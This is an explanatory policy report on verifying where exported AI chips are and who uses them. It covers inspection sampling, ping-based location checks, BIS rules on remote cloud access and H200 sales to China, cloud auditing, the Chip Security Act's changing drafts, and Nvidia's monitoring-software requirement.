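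### How many chips does an inspector have to check?

Whichever method they use, inspectors need to check only a sample. If a share f of the chips on a list is missing, and an inspector checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one missing chip is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If a fraction f of the chips is missing, the chance that n random checks all find the chip present is (1 − f)^n. For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip, the inspector needs about 299 checks if 1 per cent of the chips are missing, and about 2,995 if 0.1 per cent are.

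The formula doesn't include the total number of chips, because it treats the stock as unlimited. An exact calculation for a limited stock gives slightly smaller samples:

| Chips on the list | Missing chips (1%) | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 10 | 258 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 294 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 299 |

If 1% of the chips in a stock are missing, an inspector needs 258 random checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip in a stock of 1,000, and only 41 more in a stock of a million. The sample grows much faster with the stock if the number of missing chips is fixed, rather than the share. With 100 chips missing, she needs 294 checks for the same chance in a stock of 10,000, but about 29,500 in a stock of a million.

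But a hundred chips have little strategic importance. Building a second Colossus 1 would require diverting about 0.43 per cent of Nvidia's 2026 chips. About 690 random checks would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the missing chips, so mass production alone doesn't make sampling impractical.

Larger losses are even easier to find. Suppose Megaspeed's 50,000 unaccounted-for chips had left its sites. If an inspector with a list of all 136,000 chips it imported had asked to see seven at random, the chance that at least one was missing would have been 96 per cent.

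These figures assume that the inspector recognises every fake. If she misses half the fakes she examines, she needs 598 checks instead of 299. She also has to sample from the whole list, because she would learn nothing about other data centres by making all 299 checks at one.

### Why sampling needs a list and a way in

Inspectors can only sample chips that are on their list. BIS has no complete list of exported chips, and Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress told AI Frontiers that the agency has no reliable way of knowing where chips end up after the first export. If BIS sampled only from the licences it had issued, it would miss chips exported to countries for which no licence was needed, and most known smuggling began with such exports.

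Much of the information for a list already exists. CNAS (2025) proposed that BIS use its existing powers to require notice of every export, re-export and change of owner. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026), which estimates the cost of bills, examined one that would make companies answer the Commerce Department's requests for information even if they needed no export licence. The office expected companies that produce, sell or transfer AI chips to have the information readily available. That is plausible for Nvidia or Dell, but less so for a reseller that has since closed.

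Getting inspectors into the sites may be harder than compiling the list. BIS could make inspections a condition of a licence, but it can't do this for sales that don't need one. BIS would also need cooperation from foreign governments, and some have little interest in enforcing American rules.

Refusals make the sample less useful too. Suppose 1 per cent of the chips are missing and the owners of another 5 per cent turn inspectors away or have gone out of business. In a random sample of 299 chips, about three would be missing and inspectors would be unable to check about 15 others. BIS would have to investigate all 18, many of which might be in the countries least willing to help.

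### Which method finds more chips for the money?

In October 2026, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a study comparing ways to check a chip's location. They divided the methods into five categories: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation mechanisms. The last category covers satellite positioning, ping-based checks and topology-based methods, which estimate a chip's location from the networks it connects to.

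The researchers looked for methods that were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria, Feldgoise told Tavenner. The others all fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy. Avellar and Grunewald used a looser scale, so the two sets of judgements don't match exactly:

| Method | Avellar and Grunewald's rating for effectiveness | Does it meet all four CSET criteria? |
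| --- | --- | --- |
| Physical inspection | High | Yes |
| Video inspection | Medium | No |
| Sending in random chips | High | No |
| Ping-based check | High | Yes |

The sources disagree most about mail-in inspections. CSET's doubts about them seem justified if embassy staff only read the chips' labels. If the staff also make each chip sign a cryptographic challenge, a smuggler would gain little by sending a substitute.

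CSET compared the two methods that qualified by simulating more than 10 million scenarios, modelling what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it could be expected to detect. Physical inspections didn't find more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks in any scenario.

One reason to expect this is that ping-based checks get cheaper per chip as the number of chips grows. Once the landmarks are running, the system can check another 100,000 chips every day at almost no extra cost, whereas an inspector has to travel to each new site.

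By another estimate, inspections of a million chips might cost no more than ping-based checks. IAPS's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* calculates that about 70 inspections a month per million chips would give a 95 per cent chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months, if inspectors visited larger sites more often. It puts the cost at about $2.5 million a year per million chips, or 0.005 per cent of the chips' purchase price. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that a network of landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

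But 70 inspections a month is 840 a year, which leaves only about $3,000 for each. That might cover a local auditor, but it seems too little to send someone from Washington to Malaysia. If each visit cost $30,000, inspecting a million chips would cost $25 million a year, twice the highest estimate for the landmarks. Even at $3,000 a visit, inspecting five million chips would cost about $12.5 million a year, while the cost of the landmarks would stay roughly the same.

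The 95 per cent is also an average, and inspectors would be much less likely to visit small sites. If they chose sites at random, with each site's chance proportional to its number of chips, a site with 7,000 chips would have about a 95 per cent chance of a visit within six months, and a site with 100 chips about a 4 per cent chance.

CSET's result held in every scenario, so it is fairly robust to uncertainty about costs like these. But the scenarios all model the problem in the same way, and nobody appears to have tested the result by running either system at full scale. Anyone building such a model has to decide, for example, whether a chip that stops replying counts as detected. If so, ping-based checks catch almost every registered chip that a smuggler takes offline, but otherwise they catch very few.

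Feldgoise acknowledges ping-based checks have serious limitations. He expects location checks to make smuggling more expensive and so deter some of it, but says nobody can know how much.

CSET recommends that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets the four criteria. According to a summary on CSET's *export controls* page, the most effective system would probably combine ping-based checks with a few physical inspections.

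Combining remote checks with inspections could greatly reduce the number of visits needed, as a rough calculation shows. If ten of 1,000 data centres had secretly sold their chips, an inspector choosing sites at random would have to visit 258 to have a 95 per cent chance of reaching at least one of the ten. If the chips at 50 of the data centres, including all ten dishonest ones, had stopped replying to landmarks, she would have to visit only 12 of those 50 for the same chance. The other 38 might never be inspected, so a faulty firewall wouldn't automatically lead to an inspection.

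The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would similarly allow on-site inspections to investigate events that remote sensors had detected, according to Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023). The treaty is not on course to enter into force.

### Who would carry out the visits?

BIS already visits some foreign buyers, in what it calls end-use checks. It also looks for diversion using trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips from industry, and companies' reports of their own violations. Feldgoise says the aim is to find and break up large smuggling rings, because preventing all smuggling would be impossible.

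The Trump administration has asked for $450 million for BIS in the 2027 fiscal year, which would have to cover both licensing and enforcement. Avellar and Grunewald say even this would not fully close the gap between the agency's resources and its workload, and that its technology is outdated. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* says BIS's limited resources have made it almost impossible to crack down on chip smuggling. Bloomberg has also reported staffing shortages at the agency, according to CSET.

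Inspecting chips would take only a small part of that $450 million. According to Epoch AI, about 18 per cent of the world's AI computing power is outside the United States and China. If the same share of Nvidia's 2026 chips went to countries other than those two, there would be about a million to inspect. That would cost about 0.6 per cent of the requested budget at IAPS's price, or less than 6 per cent at $30,000 a visit, though each later year's chips would add to the cost.

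BIS would also need about 23 full-time inspectors to check one year's chips, if two inspectors spent three days on each of 840 visits, including travel. That is a small team by IAEA standards, but inspectors sent to data centres would not be available to check buyers of aircraft parts or machine tools.

Private auditors could do some of this work. BIS would have to accredit them, and it has no system for doing so yet. It would also have to make sure they were independent, since one defendant in the Super Micro case allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor. Rotating auditors, or letting BIS assign them, would make such arrangements harder.

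Chipmakers can also count their own products. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said of Megaspeed that "we've studied all their deployments of our GPUs and counted every one", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing. Even a perfect count of the chips at its sites can't show where the others went, and Nvidia has a commercial interest in the result. On 3 December 2026, CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* carried headlines reporting that Huang had acknowledged that some Nvidia chips were diverted to China.

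### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Even a thorough inspection of every declared site can miss a large secret programme, as the IAEA discovered in Iraq. Before 1991 the agency mainly checked the material and facilities that states had declared. Its inspectors regularly visited Iraq's nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha and found the declared material in order, while Iraqi scientists worked on a bomb in other buildings there and at secret sites elsewhere. Inspectors uncovered the extent of the programme only after the Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave them much wider access. Avellar and Grunewald attribute the failure partly to the agency's mechanical approach of inspecting one facility at a time.

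The IAEA later began to look at each country as a whole. Under what it calls the state-level approach, it uses a broad range of information about a country's nuclear capabilities to decide what to inspect. For example, it studies satellite images, and inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths to collect traces of undeclared material.

Chip inspectors could look beyond the list in the same way. Avellar and Grunewald note that an inspector who knows only that a company bought a very large number of chips can still tell if its building is too small to hold them.

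Electricity contracts would allow a similar check. In April 2026, Megaspeed's landlord in Malaysia ended its contract and reassigned 68.4 megawatts of capacity, Tom's Hardware reports. At 700 watts each, that could have powered at most about 98,000 H100s, with nothing left for cooling. Megaspeed had bought 136,000 chips, but it had other sites and may have used other models, so the difference doesn't show that any were missing. An auditor with the contracts for every site could have checked whether the company had enough power to run them all.

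Ping-based checks have the same weakness as the IAEA's old inspections, because a landmark can only time replies from registered chips. This is easier to fix for new Nvidia chips than it was for nuclear material in Iraq. Iraq could produce material that had never been on any IAEA list, whereas every smuggled Nvidia chip was once in Nvidia's sales records. If those records went into a registry, inspectors could look for chips that were listed but unaccounted for. Foreign inspectors could not do this for Huawei's chips, because they would know only about the ones that China chose to declare.

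## Can anyone tell who is using a chip, and for what?

A registry can record who owns an H200, and a landmark server can confirm roughly where it is, but neither can show who is using it. A chip in Malaysia may pass every location check while an engineer in Shenzhen runs it over the internet. Even an inspector standing beside the chip couldn't tell whether it was helping to design drugs or missiles.

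### One kind of arithmetic

Nvidia first sold GPUs for video games. To draw a moving scene, a computer must calculate the colours of millions of points many times a second. A GPU does this quickly by working on many points at once. Most of the work is multiplying and adding long lists of numbers, and many other jobs use the same arithmetic. A chatbot multiplies numbers that stand for a user's words by the numbers that make up the model. A drug researcher calculates the forces between atoms, and a missile designer calculates how air flows around a nose cone.

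The hardware processes all these jobs the same way because only the software determines what the numbers represent. An aircraft maker and a missile maker might run the same airflow program and change only the shape. The chip also doesn't keep a record of finished work. Its memory empties when the power goes off, so an inspector who pulled an H100 out of a rack could learn its serial number and condition but not what it had calculated.

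In its October 2022 rule, the US Bureau of Industry and Security said China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to improve the calculations behind nuclear weapons, hypersonic missiles and other arms. It also listed radar, electronic warfare and the surveillance of citizens. Several of these uses resemble civilian ones. For example, weather forecasters also process radar signals, and phone companies have to separate signals from interference.

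Uranium is easier to judge than a chip because its closeness to weapons use depends on a physical property, the share of uranium-235, which an inspector can measure with a radiation detector. Most nuclear power stations use fuel enriched to less than 5 per cent, so a stock at 60 per cent needs explaining. Some research and naval reactors also use highly enriched uranium, so the measurement can't prove intent. But an inspector can use it to work out how much more enrichment a bomb would need, and no measurement of an H100 provides a comparable figure.

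A data-centre operator can often tell from electricity use and network traffic whether a group of chips is training a large model or running a chatbot. Training keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, while a chatbot's workload rises and falls through the day as people use it. But training a model to spot ships in satellite photographs produces much the same pattern whether the customer is a coastguard or a navy.

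### Renting instead of buying

A company can also use chips without owning any, which is called remote access. It rents them from a cloud company, sends its program and data over the internet, and downloads the results. Downloading a finished 70 GB model over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes less than ten minutes, and customs officers have no shipment to inspect.

Countries also buy nuclear services abroad. A Japanese power company, for example, had its uranium enriched in France, but couldn't use it until it was shipped to Japan, where inspectors could weigh it. Someone who rents chips abroad can use them over the internet, without any shipment for inspectors to check.

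As the United States tightened its controls on China, companies built data centres in nearby countries to serve Chinese customers. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the top importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). In Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, Chinese technology companies lease about 65 per cent of data-centre capacity, according to the research company S&P Global, as cited by The Korea Times. That figure covers data-centre capacity in general, so the Chinese share of Johor's AI chips could be higher or lower.

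Well-known American companies rent to Chinese customers as well. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said in January 2025, on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, that ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, was a top customer of both Oracle and Google. He also said Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024.

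ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips supply two-fifths of China's AI computing power. Applied to its estimate of 2.8 million H100-equivalents for the country's total, that gives:

0.4 × 2.8 million = 1.12 million H100-equivalents

This figure is rough, because two-fifths may not refer to exactly the same total. But it is well above Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 for everything smuggled into China by the end of 2025. If both estimates are about right, Chinese companies have gained more from renting chips, mostly in the open, than from smuggling them.

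### Was renting ever legal?

For years BIS said that it did not regulate the renting out of computing power. The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which the agency reaffirmed in 2014. BIS reasoned that a provider of computing power is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", as quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

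In November 2023 BIS began requiring a licence to send listed chips to most other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. This plainly covered a Chinese company buying servers for its own data centre in Malaysia. BIS didn't specify in the rule whether it also covered a Malaysian company that bought servers and rented them to a Chinese one, and many companies assumed it didn't.

BIS now says it did, at least in some cases. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the agency reads "for an entity" as including any Chinese company that remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. BIS says the phrase has always meant this, and it advises companies that broke the rule to report themselves. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told ChinaTalk that on this reading the government could pursue Megaspeed for renting out chips, without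 proving that it smuggled any. Operators will no doubt answer that they relied on what BIS had published.

Nvidia applied a similar test shortly before the new rule came out. It told data-centre operators that 51 per cent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. This is a weak limit on a large operator, since one with 100,000 H100s could still rent 49,000 to Chinese customers.

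### The limit on rented computing power

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the new rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later, on the publication date given in the bureau's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*. Under the rule, a data centre outside the United States that gives Chinese companies access to a combined score of more than 12 million (about 758 H100s) needs a licence, and so does anyone who knowingly supplies it with listed chips. The limit also applies to companies from other countries under American arms embargoes, 22 countries in all according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026).

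The limit isn't a ban, since BIS will consider each application on its merits. Here is how the new limit and the older half-share test would apply to a few invented cases:

| Arrangement | Licence needed? |
| --- | --- |
| An operator in Japan with 10,000 H100s rents 500 to Chinese companies | No |
| The same operator rents them 1,000 | Yes, because 1,000 is over the limit |
| Two linked sites in Japan rent them 500 each | Yes, because BIS adds linked sites together |
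| An operator in Japan with 600 H100s rents 400 to one Chinese company | Yes, because the company uses more than half |
| An operator in Virginia rents them 10,000 | No, because the chips are in the United States |

Linked sites are connected so that they work as a single pool. The rule does not seem to add together the chips one Chinese company rents from several unconnected operators. If it doesn't, a company could rent 750 H100s from each of 100 operators and have 75,000 without any operator needing a licence. The company would struggle to train one large model on chips scattered across so many sites, but it could run a chatbot on them, because each site can serve its own users.

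A supplier can't escape the rule by avoiding questions. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable. Suppliers must ask a foreign data centre how it checks its customers and whether any of them have Chinese owners. If the data centre refuses to answer, Jones Day treats the refusal as a warning sign that the supplier has to resolve, while Holland & Knight write that BIS will presume the supplier knew.

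The duty continues after delivery. If a data centre buys chips for local customers and later rents them to Chinese ones, it must then get a licence, even though the chips haven't moved. Operators that were already over the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one, so in early December nobody could yet say how much Chinese renting the rule would stop.

BIS based the limit on where a customer's parent company has its headquarters and how much computing power the customer rents, both of which appear in business records. The limit mostly doesn't depend on what the chips are doing. The exception is for commercial recommender systems, the software that picks the next video or suggests a product. Chips that do only this don't count towards the limit if someone files a report with BIS.

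This exemption will be hard to police. ByteDance, for example, needs recommender systems for its video apps and also develops chatbots. An auditor would have to confirm that a rented cluster only ranked videos. Even if it did, ByteDance could move its recommender work there and free its other chips to train chatbots.

### Five countries and the chip factories

The rule also requires a licence to send listed chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the final user's company has its headquarters in the United States. In that case, the exporter must send BIS a monthly report naming the parties, their parent companies, the product, the quantity and the destination, according to National Law Review. Holland & Knight add that the United Arab Emirates faces a similar requirement, with an exception for companies that BIS has approved in advance.

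This would have affected most of the smuggling cases prosecutors have described. Servers like those Greg Lui allegedly sent to Malaysia and Singapore would now need a licence, so BIS would at least have the buyer's name. But a smuggler could still give BIS the same false papers he gave the manufacturer.

McGuire expects smugglers to move to other countries, such as Bhutan and Nepal. The government can add countries to the list, though probably only after the trade has shifted. But a $500 million server order from Bhutan would be far more conspicuous than one from Malaysia. McGuire would prefer a general rule that lets the US government see every purchase of that size, wherever the buyer is.

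Another part of the rule targets front companies like those that allegedly obtained chips for Huawei from TSMC. BIS already presumed that a chip made with an advanced process was a listed AI chip unless the factory could show otherwise. The new rule makes this harder to show when the designer has a Chinese parent company. McGuire says that, within some technical limits, any Chinese company, even Xiaomi for its phone chips, now needs a licence to have a foreign factory make chips at 14 nanometres or finer, a generation of manufacturing that is about a decade old.

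BIS has again based a rule on ownership instead of use. That is easier to enforce, but it also covers companies that nobody suspects. Designers based in Israel can't qualify for the rule's "authorized" status, so Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for any that BIS has not individually approved.

The rule also abolishes the data-centre branch of the validated end-user programme. Presumably this ends the inventory logs and twice-yearly reports that BIS had required of participating sites.

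### The chips in Virginia

Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Restricting Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) describes the limit on renting as a control on data centres outside the United States. Chips that stay in Virginia have never been exported, so Chinese companies can still rent as many of them as they can pay for. McGuire calls this a huge loophole and predicts that Chinese companies will move their work from Johor to Northern Virginia, which has one of the world's largest groups of data centres.

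He says the Commerce Department could close the gap immediately. WilmerHale is less sure how far the department's powers reach. It points out that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because the agency believed it couldn't regulate remote access at all unless Congress changed the law. If a court agreed, an operator in Malaysia might be able to challenge the limit too.

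How much the gap matters depends on what the controls are for. If the aim is to stop chips from disappearing, Virginia is an excellent place for them, because nobody has to watch a border and American officials can demand the operator's records. But keeping chips there doesn't limit the computing power available to Chinese companies, since a chip in Virginia is as useful to them as one in Johor.

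### Selling the H200 to China

While BIS was working out how to restrict renting, it was also approving sales. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would allow exports of the H200 to China, and BIS changed its licensing policy the next month. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets the conditions. Besides the limits on performance and volume, these include:

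- The chips must go to non-military users for non-military purposes.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, so that unauthorised parties can't use the chips remotely.
- The applicant must list remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia, Iran and North Korea.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must confirm before export that the chips match the description in the application.

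Pillsbury explains that the laboratory may test a representative sample from each batch instead of every chip. The test can catch an exporter who ships a more powerful chip than the licence allows, but it can't show what the buyer will do with the chip. The testing condition might have another benefit. Most of these chips come from Taiwan, so the condition forces them to pass through the United States, where someone could record each one's identity in a registry.

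The Commerce Department has licensed the sale of about 880,000 chips, including H200s and AMD's MI325X, to Chinese buyers, according to congressional records cited by The Korea Times. If they were all H200s, they would provide about 880,000 H100-equivalents, more than Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggling up to the end of 2025. The approved chips may not all have been delivered, and Chinese customs have reportedly held up some of them.

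The Pentagon says some of the approved buyers have ties to the Chinese military. These ties don't prove that the companies would use the chips for military work, but the rule excludes military users as well as military uses. So either the Pentagon and BIS judge these companies differently, or BIS decided that the ties didn't matter enough to exclude them.

American officials don't agree about what they are trying to prevent. In 2022 BIS justified its controls mainly by citing China's military modernisation and human rights abuses. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* gives a broader aim, which includes limiting China's ability to make advanced chips. When BIS moved to allow H200 sales to China, its head, Jeffrey Kessler, gave the commercial reason that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).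 Nvidia's Jensen Huang similarly argues that sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, whereas bans push their Chinese suppliers to improve.

The January rule partly serves each aim. The ban on military users is meant to keep the chips out of weapons work. The limits on performance and volume are meant to preserve an American lead, and would make sense even if every buyer were civilian. The decision to allow sales at all serves Nvidia's market. In November the government moved toward tighter control with a new rule, which the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote, according to BIS's announcement. A Malaysian operator now needs a licence to rent 1,000 H100s to Chinese companies, while BIS has approved the sale of several hundred thousand chips to buyers in China.

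Nuclear safeguards check whether material has been diverted from peaceful use. Exporters have disagreed about which customers to trust, but a country can import reactor fuel for decades without anyone objecting to its having more electricity. Some American officials, however, object to China having more computing power even for peaceful purposes, and inspections cannot settle that disagreement.

### Does the order fit the buyer?

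Officials can't tell from a chip what it will be used for, so they have to judge whether the buyer's stated use is plausible. Suppose a Chinese drug company applies for 64 H200s, or eight servers. Officials can check that it employs chemists, has published research, and has a room that can supply about 45 kilowatts for the chips alone. If it applied for 10,000, they would want to know why it needed a cluster fit for a large AI developer.

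This kind of check works best on small companies and shells. A shell company with no staff, no products and a newly signed lease has trouble explaining a $100 million order. But a false lease, like those alleged in the Super Micro case, can make its explanation more convincing.

It works much less well on large internet companies, because they can plausibly use tens of thousands of chips. If a company with 20,000 H200s used 500 of them for a military project, that would be 2.5 per cent of its stock, and ordinary changes in workload could easily hide that use.

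Officials could repeat the check after delivery, but BIS would need Beijing's cooperation to visit a site in China. Without it, the agency depends on what the buyer and the exporter report.

### Auditing a cloud company

A cloud company knows more about its customers than a chip seller does. It has their contracts and payment details, and it knows how many chips they use and for how long. An auditor could use these records to draw up a balance much like the one at a nuclear plant, counting chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) instead of kilograms:

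unexplained use = chip-hours run − chip-hours billed − the operator's own use

A data centre with 8,000 H100s could run them for 5.76 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Suppose that monitoring software shows 5.2 million chip-hours of use, invoices cover 4.3 million, and the operator used 0.3 million itself. That leaves 0.6 million unaccounted for, enough to keep 833 chips running all month, which is more than BIS lets the operator rent to Chinese companies without a licence. An auditor would have good reason to ask who had used them.

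The figures come from software that the operator controls, so a dishonest operator could alter them. Electricity bills would provide a partial check. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

Even if nothing in the balance is unexplained, the real user can be hidden. Suppose a company in Singapore rents 5,000 chips and pays its bills on time. It could let a company in Shenzhen use them, or train a model and send it there. The rule covers both arrangements, but the data centre's invoices would name only the Singapore company. The auditor would have to examine that company's customers and owners to find out more, which can be difficult, as Megaspeed's unclear ownership shows.

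Technical clues are also limited. A large number of logins from China would be suspicious, but a customer can route its traffic through another country. An auditor could ask to see the programs and data, but honest customers would object to exposing trade secrets or medical records. Recent Nvidia chips can shield a customer's data from the company that runs the server, which protects a weapons laboratory as well as it protects the banks and hospitals that want this feature.

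BIS has some leverage over foreign operators because they want to keep buying American chips. An operator that refuses to answer questions may lose its supply, and the Commerce Department has said it may impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion. How well this works will depend partly on how many operators BIS can audit, since each audit would need someone who understands both company ownership and data-centre software.

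Renting does have one advantage over selling for the government, because a cloud company can cut off a customer the same day it discovers who they really are, while nobody can recall an H100 that has been smuggled to Shenzhen.

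## Must exported chips be tracked today, and who objects?

In early December 2026, no American law required exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. Congress was considering the Chip Security Act, which would require one. Nvidia had just announced that some of its foreign customers would have to install its monitoring software.

### How the bill changed

Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, introduced the *Chip Security Act* in the House in May 2025. Senator Tom Cotton introduced a Senate version of the same name. Huizenga's original text would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every listed AI chip before anyone exported it, re-exported it or transferred it within a foreign country.

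Exporters with a licence or other authorisation would also have had to tell BIS promptly if they obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. This duty would probably have missed much of the known smuggling, because it began with exports that needed no licence. Commerce could also have kept a record of each chip's location and current user, in effect a chip registry.

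Huizenga and his colleagues then loosened the main requirement. Their July 2025 draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), replaced the 180 days with a year and changed "outfitted with" to "secured by". A company has to add something to a chip to outfit it with a mechanism, but it could secure the chip by sending an inspector to look at it.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. The text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) would require exporters to have a mechanism that could reliably show whether a chip had been illegally diverted, and Commerce could accept regular audits instead of a remote check. This is less strict than the location verification requirement described in Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*,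 which relies on a congressional press release.

Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits would give cheats time to prepare, and says nuclear inspectors make random visits. The IAEA does make some random and short-notice inspections, but it announces most in advance. Rehman is still right that advance warning is a risk. In the Super Micro case, the conspirators allegedly had enough warning to fill warehouses with dummies.

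In June 2026 Huizenga offered a longer version as an amendment to a larger bill. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), Commerce would first assess which methods work and what they cost. It would have to report to Congress within 210 days, propose a rule within 270 days and issue the final rule within a year.

| | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee version | June 2026 amendment |
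| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What exporters would need | Location verification on each chip | A reliable way to tell whether a chip has been diverted | The same, after Commerce has assessed the options |
| Deadline for the requirement | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Main qualification | The technique must be feasible | "To the maximum extent practicable" | The requirement must fit Commerce's own recommendations |
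| Could an audit replace a remote check? | Apparently not | Yes | Yes |

The June amendment lists the methods that Commerce could accept:

- regular audits or stocktakes at the chip's approved destination
- regular statements that every chip is accounted for, made by an American company, its subsidiary or another company that Commerce trusts
- ping-based location verification, using a trusted landmark server and secure software or firmware
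- any other method that Commerce decides can show with significant confidence that a chip has not gone to a forbidden country.

The forbidden countries would be those under American arms embargoes, including China, and any others Commerce added. Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies.

The amendment is weaker than the original bill in some ways but broader in others. Commerce could demand information for its registry from anyone who designs, makes, sells, guards, distributes or exports the chips, not only from licence holders. In principle, that would include the Singapore reseller in the earlier example. The new security requirements would apply to Nvidia as a designer but not to TSMC, which only manufactures the chips. They would cover only chips that are meant for data centres and leave the United States.

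They would also take effect only when someone exports or transfers a chip. An H100 that reached Malaysia in 2024 and stays with the same owner would not need a location check, though Commerce could still add it to the registry.

### Where the bill stands

Congress rarely passes a bill like this on its own, so the bill's supporters want to include it in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report republished by Senator Jim Banks' office, said in July that a package of changes to the Senate's defence bill would include the Act. By 11 November, the Senate version included it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The Senate version also included the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress more control over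 chip sales, and the Match Act, which would press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China.

The two chambers still had to agree on a final text. Lawmakers circulated revised wording during November, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), so Congress may not adopt the June provisions as Huizenga wrote them. The Republican speaker of the House and the Democratic leader both supported adding chip restrictions. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

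President Trump had not endorsed the Act, but his administration's AI Action Plan had recommended exploring location verification, and he may be reluctant to veto a defence bill that contains money he wants. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Marketplace (*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026) that there was as much as a 65 per cent chance of at least a couple of the chip measures passing. Those might not include the Chip Security Act, which supporters will have to reintroduce if Congress doesn't pass it before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027.

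Tracking would not start immediately even if the bill passed. If Trump signed the June version on 31 December 2026, the final rule would be due at the end of 2027. By then, at Nvidia's 2026 rate of sales, roughly another million chips would have gone to countries other than the United States and China.

### Nvidia's requirements for its customers

Nvidia's requirements have become stricter over time, while the bill's have become looser. When Nvidia first described its Fleet Intelligence monitoring software in December 2025, customers could choose whether to install it. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, concluded that the software was unlikely to be much of a barrier to smuggling because an operator could decline to use it.

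Nvidia later began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol in the software if they want to become official partners, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Tom's Hardware. Partners get Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to scarce chips, so companies have a reason to agree. Nvidia had not said whether existing partners would also have to enrol to keep their status.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia extended the requirement to all neoclouds based outside the United States. It said the software would help confirm chips' identity and location during BIS checks, and that its own staff would keep visiting customers after delivery. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia did not disclose how it would enforce the requirement or what would happen to a company that refused. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence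 obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Nvidia also did not give a start date or explain how it would verify locations during an audit.

Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Trading Center's *Azioni Nvidia, controlli obbligatori per i neocloud esteri* points out that this says little about coverage, because Nvidia did not say how many GPUs the requirement applies to. As a rough comparison:

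100,000 ÷ 10.4 million = about 1%

The 10.4 million figure is Epoch AI's estimate of Nvidia's combined sales in 2025 and 2026. Many of those chips belong to American companies, which the requirement does not cover, so the share of foreign neoclouds' chips is probably higher. But Megaspeed alone imported at least 136,000 GPUs.

The requirement also does not cover resellers that buy servers and ship them on, because they are not neoclouds. A shell company could avoid it by claiming to be an ordinary business buying servers for its own use. To cover these buyers, Nvidia would have to impose similar terms itself or get server makers such as Dell and Super Micro to do so.

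### What Congress heard in December

Nvidia made its announcement the day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke privately to House members on 1 December. Its general counsel, Tim Teter, spoke to them privately the next day, and Huang testified publicly to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December.

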